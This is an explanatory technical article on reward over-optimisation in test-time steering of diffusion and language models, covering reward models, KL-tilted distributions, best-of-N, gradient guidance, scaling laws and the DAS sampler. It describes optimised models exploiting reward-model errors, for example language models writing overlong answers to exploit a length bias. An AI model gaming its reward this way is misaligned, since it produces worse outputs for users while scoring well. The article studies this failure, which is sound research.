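# Reward over-optimisation when generative models are steered at test time, and the defences against it

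## How a learned reward steers a model while it generates

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images, text or other data resembling the examples it learned from. Most image models learn from captioned pictures from the web, whose statistics only partly match what people want when they type a prompt. To narrow this gap, developers train a second network, the reward model, to score outputs roughly as people would. They can then use the score to steer the generative model while it produces each output, which is called test-time steering or, in much of the literature, test-time or inference-time alignment. The unsteered model is called the base model, and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, usually stay frozen.

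The score is a proxy reward that stands in for true quality, meaning what people want from the output. The two agree well enough for modest steering to help. Under strong steering, the score can keep rising while the images or answers get worse or start to look alike.

### Sampling images and text

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, clean images $x_0$ receive Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) over $T$ small steps, until nothing of the picture remains. The noisy image at step $t$ has a simple form:

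$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows. The network takes $x_t$, the step number and the prompt $c$, and learns to predict $\epsilon$. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, then repeatedly runs the network and removes part of the predicted noise, typically for tens of steps. Stable Diffusion, the open image model used in many experiments in this field, does this in a compressed representation called a latent, then decodes the result into pixels.

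Steering depends heavily on one by-product of this loop. At any intermediate step the sampler can rearrange the equation above, put in the network's noise prediction, and obtain a predicted clean image:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Predicting the noise and predicting the clean image are equivalent tasks, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. The predicted clean image, $\hat x_0$, estimates the average of all the clean images that could have led to the noisy image $x_t$ (Kim, Gouk and Hospedales, 2025, *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*). Early in sampling, that average covers many different images, so it is blurry. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) scored the predicted clean image at each of 40 steps. Every image scored low up to about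 step 15, and the scores could reliably separate good generations from bad ones only from about step 30.

A language model writes text in order, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The sampler draws one, appends it and runs the network again. A half-finished answer is therefore a fixed opening with the rest missing, whereas a half-finished image is a rough version of the whole. Tokens are also discrete, with nothing halfway between two of them, so methods that change an output by small continuous amounts, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, are hard to apply to text.

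### Training a reward model from choices

Most reward models learn from preference data, records of which of two or more outputs people preferred. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, set out in their survey. If $r(c,x)$ is the score of output $x$ for prompt $c$, the probability that a person prefers $x^w$ to $x^l$ is

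$$P(x^w \succ x^l)=\sigma\big(r(c,x^w)-r(c,x^l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Equal scores give each output a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(c,x^w)-r(c,x^l))$ over the recorded choices, which raises the preferred output's score relative to the other's, most strongly where the reward model had the order wrong. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score for a given prompt would leave it unchanged, and a score has no meaning in isolation.

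Five image scorers recur throughout the research on steering, and they learned from quite different material.

The CLIP score measures how closely an image matches its prompt, without using human judgments of quality. CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), is a pair of networks trained on 400 million image–text pairs to give matching images and texts similar vectors. The score is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the prompt's. *CLIPScore* (2021) multiplies this similarity by 2.5 and replaces negative values with zero.

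The Aesthetic Score predicts ratings instead of choices. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, fitted a linear model on CLIP's image vectors to ratings from 1 to 10, using 176,000 ratings of AI-generated images, 15,000 logos and 250,000 photographs. The score doesn't depend on the prompt, so an attractive picture of a dog scores equally well if the user asked for a cathedral. Scores also vary widely by artist and style. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, scored 81,444 artworks and found that 208 of 214 pictures by the painter Edouard Cortès reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality, compared with one of 762 by Picasso. None of 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6.

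In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP further to produce PickScore. They used 583,747 choices by 4,375 users of a web app, who judged images for prompts they had written themselves.

HPSv2 is also a retrained CLIP. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, hired 57 contractors without special training in art and collected 798,090 choices, 645,090 of them for training. The images came from nine generative models and a set of ordinary photographs. The dataset lacked high-quality photographs, which *HPSv3* (2025) later set out to add.

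ImageReward starts from BLIP, another network for images and text. Xu and colleagues asked trained annotators to rank four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts, which yielded 136,892 pairs.

The table gives the percentage of choices between two images that these scores predict correctly on three of the datasets. Liu and colleagues compiled the figures.

| Scorer | ImageReward's data | HPSv2's data | PickScore's data |
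|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 54.3 | 71.2 | 60.8 |
| Aesthetic Score | 57.4 | 72.6 | 56.8 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 70.6 | 61.1 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 83.3 | 67.4 |
| PickScore | 62.9 | 79.8 | 70.5 |

Random guessing gets 50% in the first two columns and 56.8% in the last, where ties earn partial credit, so the Aesthetic Score does no better than chance on PickScore's data. HPSv2 and PickScore are each the most accurate on their own dataset, and Liu and colleagues interpret the wider pattern as specialisation, with a scorer's accuracy depending on how closely the test resembles its training data. Some of the shortfall comes from disagreement between people. Wu and colleagues report that two individuals agreed on 65.3% of the pairs in ImageReward's test set and 78.1% of those in their own. Still, the three scorers trained on these datasets get between a sixth and about a third of choices wrong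 on their own data, even before a search exploits their errors.

### KL divergence and the tilted distribution

For a given prompt, a generative model defines a probability distribution over outputs, $p_{\text{base}}(x)$. Steering replaces it with another distribution, $p(x)$. The standard measure of how far the new one has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}$$

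With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If steering restricted a model to outputs that normally have a total probability of one tenth, without changing their relative probabilities, the divergence would be $\log 10$, about 2.3 nats. It would be infinite if steering produced outputs to which the base model gives zero probability.

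Maximising expected reward alone would put all the probability on the single highest-scoring output, however odd. The usual objective therefore charges a price $\gamma$ for every nat of movement:

$$J(p)=\sum_x p(x)\,r(x)-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})$$

The best $p$ has an exact formula, and the derivation is short. Since $r(x)=\gamma\log e^{r(x)/\gamma}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

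$$J(p)=-\gamma\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\gamma}}$$

The denominator does not sum to 1. Call its sum $Z$ and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\gamma}$$

Substituting $p^*$ into the previous line gives $J(p)=\gamma\log Z-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term does not depend on $p$, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $p=p^*$. So the optimum, usually called the tilted distribution, is the base distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

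Lowering the temperature $\gamma$ makes the tilt steeper. Suppose the base model produces image B ten times as often as image A, and A scores one point higher. At $\gamma=1$ the tilt multiplies the odds of A relative to B by $e$, about 2.7, so B is still more likely. At $\gamma=0.1$ the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, which makes A about 2,200 times as likely as B. An output that has zero probability under the base model still has zero probability at any temperature.

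The tilted distribution is hard to sample from exactly because $Z$ is a sum over every possible image or text, so practical methods use approximations. Kim and colleagues sort most of these methods into two groups, those that try to sample from the distribution and those that look for its peak. Faithful sampling produces a wider variety of good outputs than searching for the peak, which keeps leading to the same few.

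### Four ways to steer

Best-of-N selection, the simplest method, draws N finished outputs from the base model, scores them all and keeps the top one. It needs only a score from the reward model, and it works the same way on text and images. Kirstain and colleagues generated images from different starting noises and slightly reworded prompts, then used PickScore to choose among them. When human raters compared the images, PickScore's choice had a win rate of 71.4% against the model's ordinary output and 85.1% against the Aesthetic Score's choice. The method requires N complete generations, and it can't return anything better than the best of them.

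Reward gradients intervene during sampling. A diffusion model's noise prediction also yields a direction, the score function $\nabla\log p(x_t)$, in which a small change makes the noisy image more probable. Xie, Guo and Gong (2026), in *HyperAlign*, write the steered direction as the base model's own plus a reward term:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_{\text{base}}(x_t\mid c)+\lambda\,\nabla_{x_t}r(\hat x_0,c)$$

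At each step, the sampler predicts the clean image, scores it, computes how to change $x_t$ to raise the score, and adds a push of strength $\lambda$ in that direction. For a finished image, this push follows directly from the gradient of the tilted distribution's logarithm, $\nabla\log p_{\text{base}}+\nabla r/\gamma$. At earlier steps it is an approximation, because the sampler scores a single blurred average of all the images that could still emerge. The standard version also takes a lot of computation because, as Jeon and Kim (2026) note in *RadAG*, it has to propagate the gradient back through the entire generator at every step. Their variant stops the gradient partway and takes 30–65% less time than the gradient-based and candidate-based methods they compared.

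Noise optimisation changes the sampler's input and leaves the sampling procedure alone. Once the random noise $z$ is fixed, a diffusion sampler is a deterministic function $M(z)$ that turns noise into an image. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) start from a random $z$ and adjust it by gradient steps to increase $r(M(z))$. They prove that, if the reward varies smoothly with the noise, every sufficiently small step raises the expected reward until the gradient vanishes. In a toy model whose samples fill a ring, 100 steps gathered the samples around the local peaks of the reward. The method avoids the blurred early predictions because it scores the finished image, but it must run the whole sampler for each step. The basic version does not constrain $z$ to remain a plausible random draw.

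Sequential Monte Carlo runs many partial samples, called particles, in parallel. At intervals, the algorithm weights each particle by its predicted reward, copies those with high weights and drops the rest. For images, it computes this reward from the predicted clean image; for text, it has to estimate how a partial answer will turn out. With correct weights and enough particles, the remaining samples follow the tilted distribution, and the method doesn't require a gradient. Kim and colleagues point out that the approximation can be poor with the few particles that people usually have the compute to run. A related family of methods searches a tree of possible sampling paths. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025), a tutorial on the field, covers these methods in a separate chapter.

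### Steering compared with fine-tuning

The main alternative is fine-tuning, which changes the base model's weights to raise the expected reward across a set of training prompts. Developers do this training once, and the model then generates at its normal speed, using the same weights for every prompt and user.

Tang and colleagues list two drawbacks of fine-tuning: each new reward requires another round of training, and training usually covers a limited set of prompts, from which the model has to generalise to unfamiliar ones. Steering adapts to each prompt and can use a new reward immediately. This is useful when the reward represents one person's preferences. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits separate rewards to the choices of 631 Pick-a-Pic users, and fine-tuning a separate image model for each of them would be cumbersome.

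Test-time methods instead require extra computation for every output. Xie and colleagues say that gradient-based optimisation of a single image takes several minutes or more on the larger transformer-based diffusion models. They also argue that fine-tuning pursues the reward too far, while test-time methods don't raise it enough. Kim and colleagues disagree about test-time methods, arguing that some existing ones raise the reward too little and others pursue it too far. Their view seems safer, since freezing the base model does not by itself limit how far an optimiser can change the noise or the latent to increase the reward.

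### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

Over-optimisation means optimising the proxy reward past the point where true quality starts to fall. Reward hacking means producing outputs that score highly by exploiting errors in the reward model. A single image can show reward hacking, for example when a texture too faint for people to see raises its score. Detecting over-optimisation requires comparing outputs from weaker and stronger steering.

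Published papers use "reward hacking" and "reward over-optimisation" more loosely. Liu and colleagues treat them as synonyms, defining reward hacking under the heading of reward model over-optimisation. Xie and colleagues write "reward over-optimization (e.g., reward hacking)", which makes hacking one example of over-optimisation, and they list lost diversity among its results. Kim and colleagues also use the terms as synonyms, but they describe the mechanism of hacking narrowly, as the exploitation of meaningless noise patterns. In their experiments, they detect over-optimisation by a fall in the scores from held-out reward models, which were not used for steering.

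Tang and colleagues differ most from the others in how they define reward hacking. They use "out-of-distribution reward hacking" for samples that have high rewards but that the base model would no longer produce. The definition depends on distance from the base model, not human judgement. A strange image with a high reward therefore counts as a hack even if people love it, and a dull, familiar image with an undeservedly high reward does not.

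## Why pushing the reward too far makes outputs worse and more alike

Strong steering damages images in two ways. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes semantic collapse, in which the content becomes unrecognisable, from diversity collapse, in which the images lose their variety. Researchers usually detect semantic collapse with held-out reward models and diversity collapse by measuring how much pairs of images differ. Semantic collapse depends on errors in the reward model, but diversity collapse can happen even when every score is correct.

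### Selection favours overrated outputs

When a reward model is used to pick one of N candidates, the winner may have the top score because it is good, because the model overrates it, or both. Each additional candidate is another chance for a badly overrated output to win.

A small example shows how this can make quality rise and then fall. Let $u$ be the percentile of an output's proxy reward among all the outputs the base model could produce for a prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. For a random draw from the base model, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose true quality equals $u$ for the bottom 95% of outputs, so the reward model ranks them perfectly, and 0 for the top 5%, which score highly only by mistake.

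The winner's percentile is below a given $u$ only if all N candidates are below it, which has probability $u^N$. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile, $Nu^{N-1}$. Outputs above 0.95 contribute nothing, so the expected quality of the winner is

$$\int_0^{0.95}u\cdot Nu^{N-1}\,du=\frac{N}{N+1}\,0.95^{\,N+1}$$

The first factor is the winner's average percentile, which approaches 1 as N grows. The second factor shrinks towards zero because a large set of candidates almost always includes one from the faulty 5%.

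| N | Winner's average proxy percentile | Chance of a faulty winner | Expected true quality | KL bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.45 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 56% | 0.39 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 96% | 0.04 | 3.17 |

Quality peaks at four candidates, while the proxy percentile keeps rising. With 16 candidates, the search does worse than accepting the first draw. A better reward model would move the peak to a larger number of candidates. If only the top 1% were faulty, quality would peak at 0.81, with nine or ten candidates.

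The last column measures how far best-of-N moves from the base model. The base density of $u$ is 1 and the winner's is $Nu^{N-1}$, so the KL divergence between them is

$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\!\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

because the average of $\log u$ for the winner is $-1/N$. Many papers treated this formula as the exact divergence between best-of-N and the base model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the true divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The bound is close when the N draws are unlikely to include the same output twice, as with most images and long texts. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*,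 extended it to continuous outputs, where it is exact if the scores are continuous and no two outputs share one.

Random error in the scores would not be enough to make quality fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, considered a proxy score that equals true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both are normally distributed, with averages of zero, the expected quality of an output with score $s$ is

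$$E[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, each extra point of score brings only half a point of quality on average, so the winner is worse than its score suggests. Quality falls as scores rise only if errors are especially large or common among the highest scores, as in the example.

### Unfamiliar outputs and gradient search

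Scoring errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring outputs partly because very high scores often go to unusual outputs. A reward model learns from a limited collection of images or texts, and its training does little to determine the scores of outputs unlike them. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. It may learn to reward length even when extra words no longer help. They had seen optimised language models write very long answers to questions that needed short ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a general pattern in which strong optimisation produces kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, and superficial signs of quality dominate their scores.

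How quickly a search finds outputs that exploit the reward model's errors depends on the method. Beirami and colleagues' formula for best-of-N implies that selection can make an output at most N times as likely as it was under the base model. An image that the base model produces once in a billion draws is therefore selected at most 64 times in a billion runs of best-of-64. This means selection mostly finds errors among outputs that the base model already produces fairly often.

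Gradient search has no such limit. It calculates how each number in an image or latent affects the score, then changes them all at once in the directions that raise it. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, a latent usually has 16,384 numbers. Suppose the score responds equally strongly to each number, rising with some and falling with others. If every number moves up or down at random by the same small amount, most of the effects cancel. The best of 1,000 such random changes raises the score by about 3.2 times the effect of a typical one. Moving each number by the same amount in the direction that raises the score produces 128 times the typical effect (the square root of 16,384).

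Real reward models behave roughly like this over small distances, which is why it is so easy to use gradients to find adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that get badly wrong scores. Noise optimisation is somewhat less vulnerable because every change has to pass through the generator before it reaches the image, but it can still produce noise vectors that random sampling would almost never produce.

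Research on fine-tuning supports this. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) blames the sharp, brittle gradients of learned rewards for severe over-optimisation in methods that train an image model by backpropagating through the reward model. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that reinforcement learning, which needs only the score, is less prone to the problem. It also needs more samples to reach the same reward, so it may be less prone partly because it optimises more slowly.

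### Where true quality peaks

Finding the point where quality starts to fall requires judging a very large number of outputs, and human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following language model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers used 90% of the labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, except in one experiment that tested the penalty's effect.

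The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. With the base model's average gold score set to zero and $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ the later decline, and each method has its own pair. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best-of-N peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The gain falls back to zero at $d=\alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small amounts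 of optimisation, because its slope at zero is infinite.

Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the gold score peaked. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of $\alpha$ worked for every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell steadily as the proxies grew, which moved the peak further out. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold score mainly to failures on unfamiliar outputs, and take the falling $\beta$ as a sign that larger reward models are more robust. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that threshold, gold scores improved with more data, generally faster for larger proxies, but the researchers found no equally simple formula for the effect.

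The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it performed better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The optimisation method mattered a great deal. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement, yet its gold score peaked higher when the two methods were compared at equal proxy scores. A KL divergence that signals over-optimisation with one method may therefore be harmless with another.

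One of their test questions, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how noisy individual cases are. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions, and they are based on gold scores that can themselves be wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

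Later work has confirmed and partly explained the main pattern. Mroueh proved that the early square-root growth reflects a general ceiling: if rewards under the base model have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gain can't exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Best-of-4 on normally distributed rewards gains $1.03\sigma$, close to its ceiling of $1.13\sigma$. Doubling the gain takes about four times the KL, which for large $N$ means raising the number of candidates from $N$ to roughly $N^4$. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that true quality has at most one turning point as optimisation increases, under a broad class of test-time methods that includes best-of-N.

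In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved that, in a simplified model, the best achievable gain grows like $\sqrt{\min(\log M,K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, further optimisation adds risk without raising the achievable gain, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. The rule explained 97–99% of the variation in their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

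The newest results suggest that a more accurate reward model is not always a safer one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied language models that judge short stories. It used a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard and smaller judges to train a story-writing model. With one 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving a verdict, the writer's gold-standard rating rose to 803 on the Elo scale used in chess, then fell to 501. At that stage, a writer trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge was rated 542. Larger judges helped, even when they were bigger than the writer.

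However, a judge's accuracy was a poor guide to how good a writer it would produce. Judges that answered without reasoning were less accurate on fixed pairs of stories, yet produced better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal test loss withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their combination of model size and training data. Raychev and colleagues also varied the training method, and this pattern does not seem to hold in their results. The accuracy of PickScore or HPSv2 on fixed pairs of images is therefore weak evidence of how reliable either scorer would remain under intensive search.

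### Early scores come from blurred images

Methods that steer a diffusion model during sampling face another problem because they must score images before they are finished. They usually score the model's blurry prediction of the clean image, and Xu and colleagues found these scores reliable only late in sampling. Zhang and colleagues note that developers normally train reward models on finished images, so intermediate ones are unfamiliar inputs.

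Even a reward model with no errors on finished images could mislead a sampler at this stage. To follow the tilted distribution exactly, a method has to value a noisy image $x_t$ by all the finished images it could still become:

$$V(x_t)=\gamma\log E\!\left[e^{r(x_0)/\gamma}\mid x_t\right]$$

Most methods estimate a noisy image's value as $r(\hat x_0)$, the score of the average of the finished images it could become. Suppose a noisy image could become a dog facing left or a dog facing right, and either finished picture would score 2. Its correct value is 2, but the average of the two pictures is a double exposure, which might score 0. Another noisy image can become only one mediocre picture, worth 1. Its average is that picture, so it scores 1 and ranks above the better candidate. In this case, the error also favours the image with fewer possible outcomes, which reduces variety.

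Lee and colleagues list the inaccuracy of these predictions at high noise as a limitation of their method. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that the early steps determine which broad kind of image emerges, while later steps add fine detail. The inaccuracy therefore matters most for composition, because the scores are least reliable in the early steps.

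### A correct reward can also narrow the outputs

Variety can disappear without any error in the scores. Suppose the base model produces two kinds of image equally often, and the reward correctly gives 1 to the first and 2 to the second. Under the tilted distribution, the better kind has a share of

$$\frac{e^{2/\gamma}}{e^{1/\gamma}+e^{2/\gamma}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\gamma}}$$

The favoured kind of picture makes up 73% of outputs at $\gamma=1$ and 99.3% at $\gamma=0.2$. At the lower temperature, someone who requests ten pictures will usually get ten of the same kind. Each may be good, but the set is worse if the person wanted a choice. The KL divergence is only 0.65 nats, about the same as the bound for best-of-4, so one kind of output can almost disappear even when the divergence is small.

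*MIRO* (2025) gives a general proof that, as the temperature falls, the tilted distribution concentrates arbitrarily close to the highest-scoring samples. Jena and colleagues prove that, for any reward, only the single top-scoring image remains when there is no KL term. They call this reward hacking, although it requires no error in the reward model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising expected reward, and that a KL penalty only opposes it.

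Jena and colleagues present their proof as a reply to the paper on DRaFT, a fine-tuning method that backpropagates through the reward model. That paper attributed the problem to deficiencies in existing rewards. Both explanations have some merit. A better reward model would change which image scores highest, but the objective would still favour a single image.

Training can make outputs less varied even where the tilted distribution would not. If the reward is 1 for every valid output and 0 for the rest, the tilted distribution at very low temperature is the base distribution restricted to valid outputs, which keeps all their variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a trained model may lose that variety because a real network usually can't represent this distribution exactly. Among the distributions it can represent, those with the highest share of valid outputs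 tend to repeat a few safe ones, so training with a weak KL penalty moves the model towards repetition.

The loss of variety is clear in fine-tuned image models. Jena and colleagues used DRaFT to fine-tune SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, with PickScore as the reward, then asked it for an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn. The images scored highly but lacked the base model's variety of poses and backgrounds. They restored much of that variety by letting the base model control the early steps and the fine-tuned model the late ones. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred this mixture to DRaFT alone for both diversity and quality. This supports the view that early steps determine how varied the images are, and suggests that people notice when variety is lost.

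Zhang and colleagues compared models at nearly the same Aesthetic Score, about 7. Images from DDPO, a reinforcement learning method, and AlignProp, a backpropagation method, had converged on similar styles, backgrounds and sunlight. Images from their method, TDPO, which assigns a separate reward to each denoising step, appeared to stay more varied.

Lee and colleagues report results for Stable Diffusion v1.5 on 40 simple animal prompts, with the Aesthetic Score as the reward and ImageReward as the held-out reward. They measure diversity by the average LPIPS distance, a learned measure of how different two images look. Their own method, DAV, fine-tunes the model on the results of a test-time search. DAS steers by sequential Monte Carlo without changing the model's weights.

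| Method | Aesthetic Score | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAS | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

All four fine-tuned models lost diversity, and TDPO lost the most, contrary to the impression given by Zhang and colleagues' images. The comparison is uneven, though, because Lee and colleagues used the last checkpoints before over-optimisation for DDPO and DRaFT, but a fixed point in training for TDPO. The order of the first three fine-tuning methods on ImageReward also means little, because their scores varied widely across the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.01 for DDPO.

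Human judges have confirmed the loss of quality in flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models. *GRPO-Guard* presents a method for limiting harmful training updates in these models, and its supplement examines a model that had over-optimised its reward. The model's predicted images at noisy steps contained little beyond the main subjects, such as a dog and a table, and its finished images still had noise and artefacts. Evaluators compared 100 pairs of images on each of two tasks and clearly preferred those from the model trained with GRPO-Guard's limits.

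How much variety is lost depends on the method as well as the reward. In *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025), the standard algorithm PPO produced the least varied images for all four animals tested. LOOP, which scores each image relative to the others generated for the same prompt, achieved higher rewards and more variety than PPO, and both increased with the number of images generated per prompt. In Lee and colleagues' results, DRaFT and DAS reached the same Aesthetic Score of 7.22, but DRaFT's diversity fell from 0.65 to 0.46, while DAS kept all of the base model's diversity.

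## The case for staying close to the base model

A base model learns what a plausible picture looks like from a large collection of images, far more data than the reward models that steer it are trained on. One response to over-optimisation is therefore to use the base model to determine which outputs are plausible, and the reward model only to choose among them. In practice, this means sampling from the tilted distribution instead of searching for the output with the highest score.

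*Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models Without Reward Over-Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) gives this idea a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose every image is either good or not, and the probability that image $x$ is good is proportional to $e^{r(x)/\gamma}$. By Bayes' rule, the good images then follow the tilted distribution, with the base model as the prior and the reward model providing the likelihood. A bizarre image with a high reward has a tiny prior probability, so it remains rare unless its reward is high enough to outweigh the prior.

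The temperature $\gamma$ determines how strongly the reward can override the base model. If the rewards for a prompt span a range $R$, tilting can make an image at most $e^{R/\gamma}$ times as likely as it was under the base model. With $R=3$ and $\gamma=1$, the limit is about 20, the same as for best-of-20. At $\gamma=0.1$, it is about $10^{13}$, so high that it hardly constrains the tilting.

### How DAS samples the tilted distribution

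Kim, Kim and Park's method, DAS (Diffusion Alignment as Sampling), is a version of sequential Monte Carlo that works with few particles. It starts from several samples of pure noise, 16 by default, and takes them through 100 denoising steps together. At step $t$ it aims for an intermediate distribution

$$\pi_t(x_t)\propto p_t(x_t)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda_t}{\gamma}\,\hat r(x_t)\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the base model's distribution of noisy images at that step, and $\hat r(x_t)$ is the score of the predicted clean image. The factor $\lambda_t$ increases the reward's weight gradually, a technique called tempering. After $k$ steps, it equals $1.008^k-1$, capped at 1, so the reward has about 8% of its full weight after 10 steps, 49% after 50 and all of it after roughly 90. The reward therefore has little influence while the predicted images are still blurry and their scores unreliable.

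Each particle then takes a denoising step with a push towards higher reward. If the base model would draw the next noisy image from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\theta(x_t)$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$, DAS draws it from

$$m(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)=\mathcal N\!\left(\mu_\theta(x_t)+\sigma_t^2\,\frac{\lambda_{t-1}}{\gamma}\,\nabla\hat r(x_t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\right)$$

The push alone would be ordinary reward-gradient steering, with all its inaccuracies. DAS corrects for them by giving each particle a weight:

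$$w=\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{m(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}\cdot\frac{\exp(\lambda_{t-1}\hat r(x_{t-1})/\gamma)}{\exp(\lambda_t\hat r(x_t)/\gamma)}$$

The first fraction compares how likely the same move is under the base model and under the steered sampler. It is small when the gradient has pushed the particle somewhere the base model would rarely go. The second fraction is large when the predicted reward has improved.

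Finally, DAS checks whether a few particles hold most of the weight. It computes the effective sample size, $1/\sum_n W_n^2$, from the normalised weights $W_n$. Sixteen equally weighted particles have an effective sample size of 16, but if two of them share all the weight equally, it falls to 2. When the effective sample size is below a threshold, DAS copies the heavier particles, drops the lighter ones and resets the weights. Otherwise, it keeps all the particles, which preserves variety.

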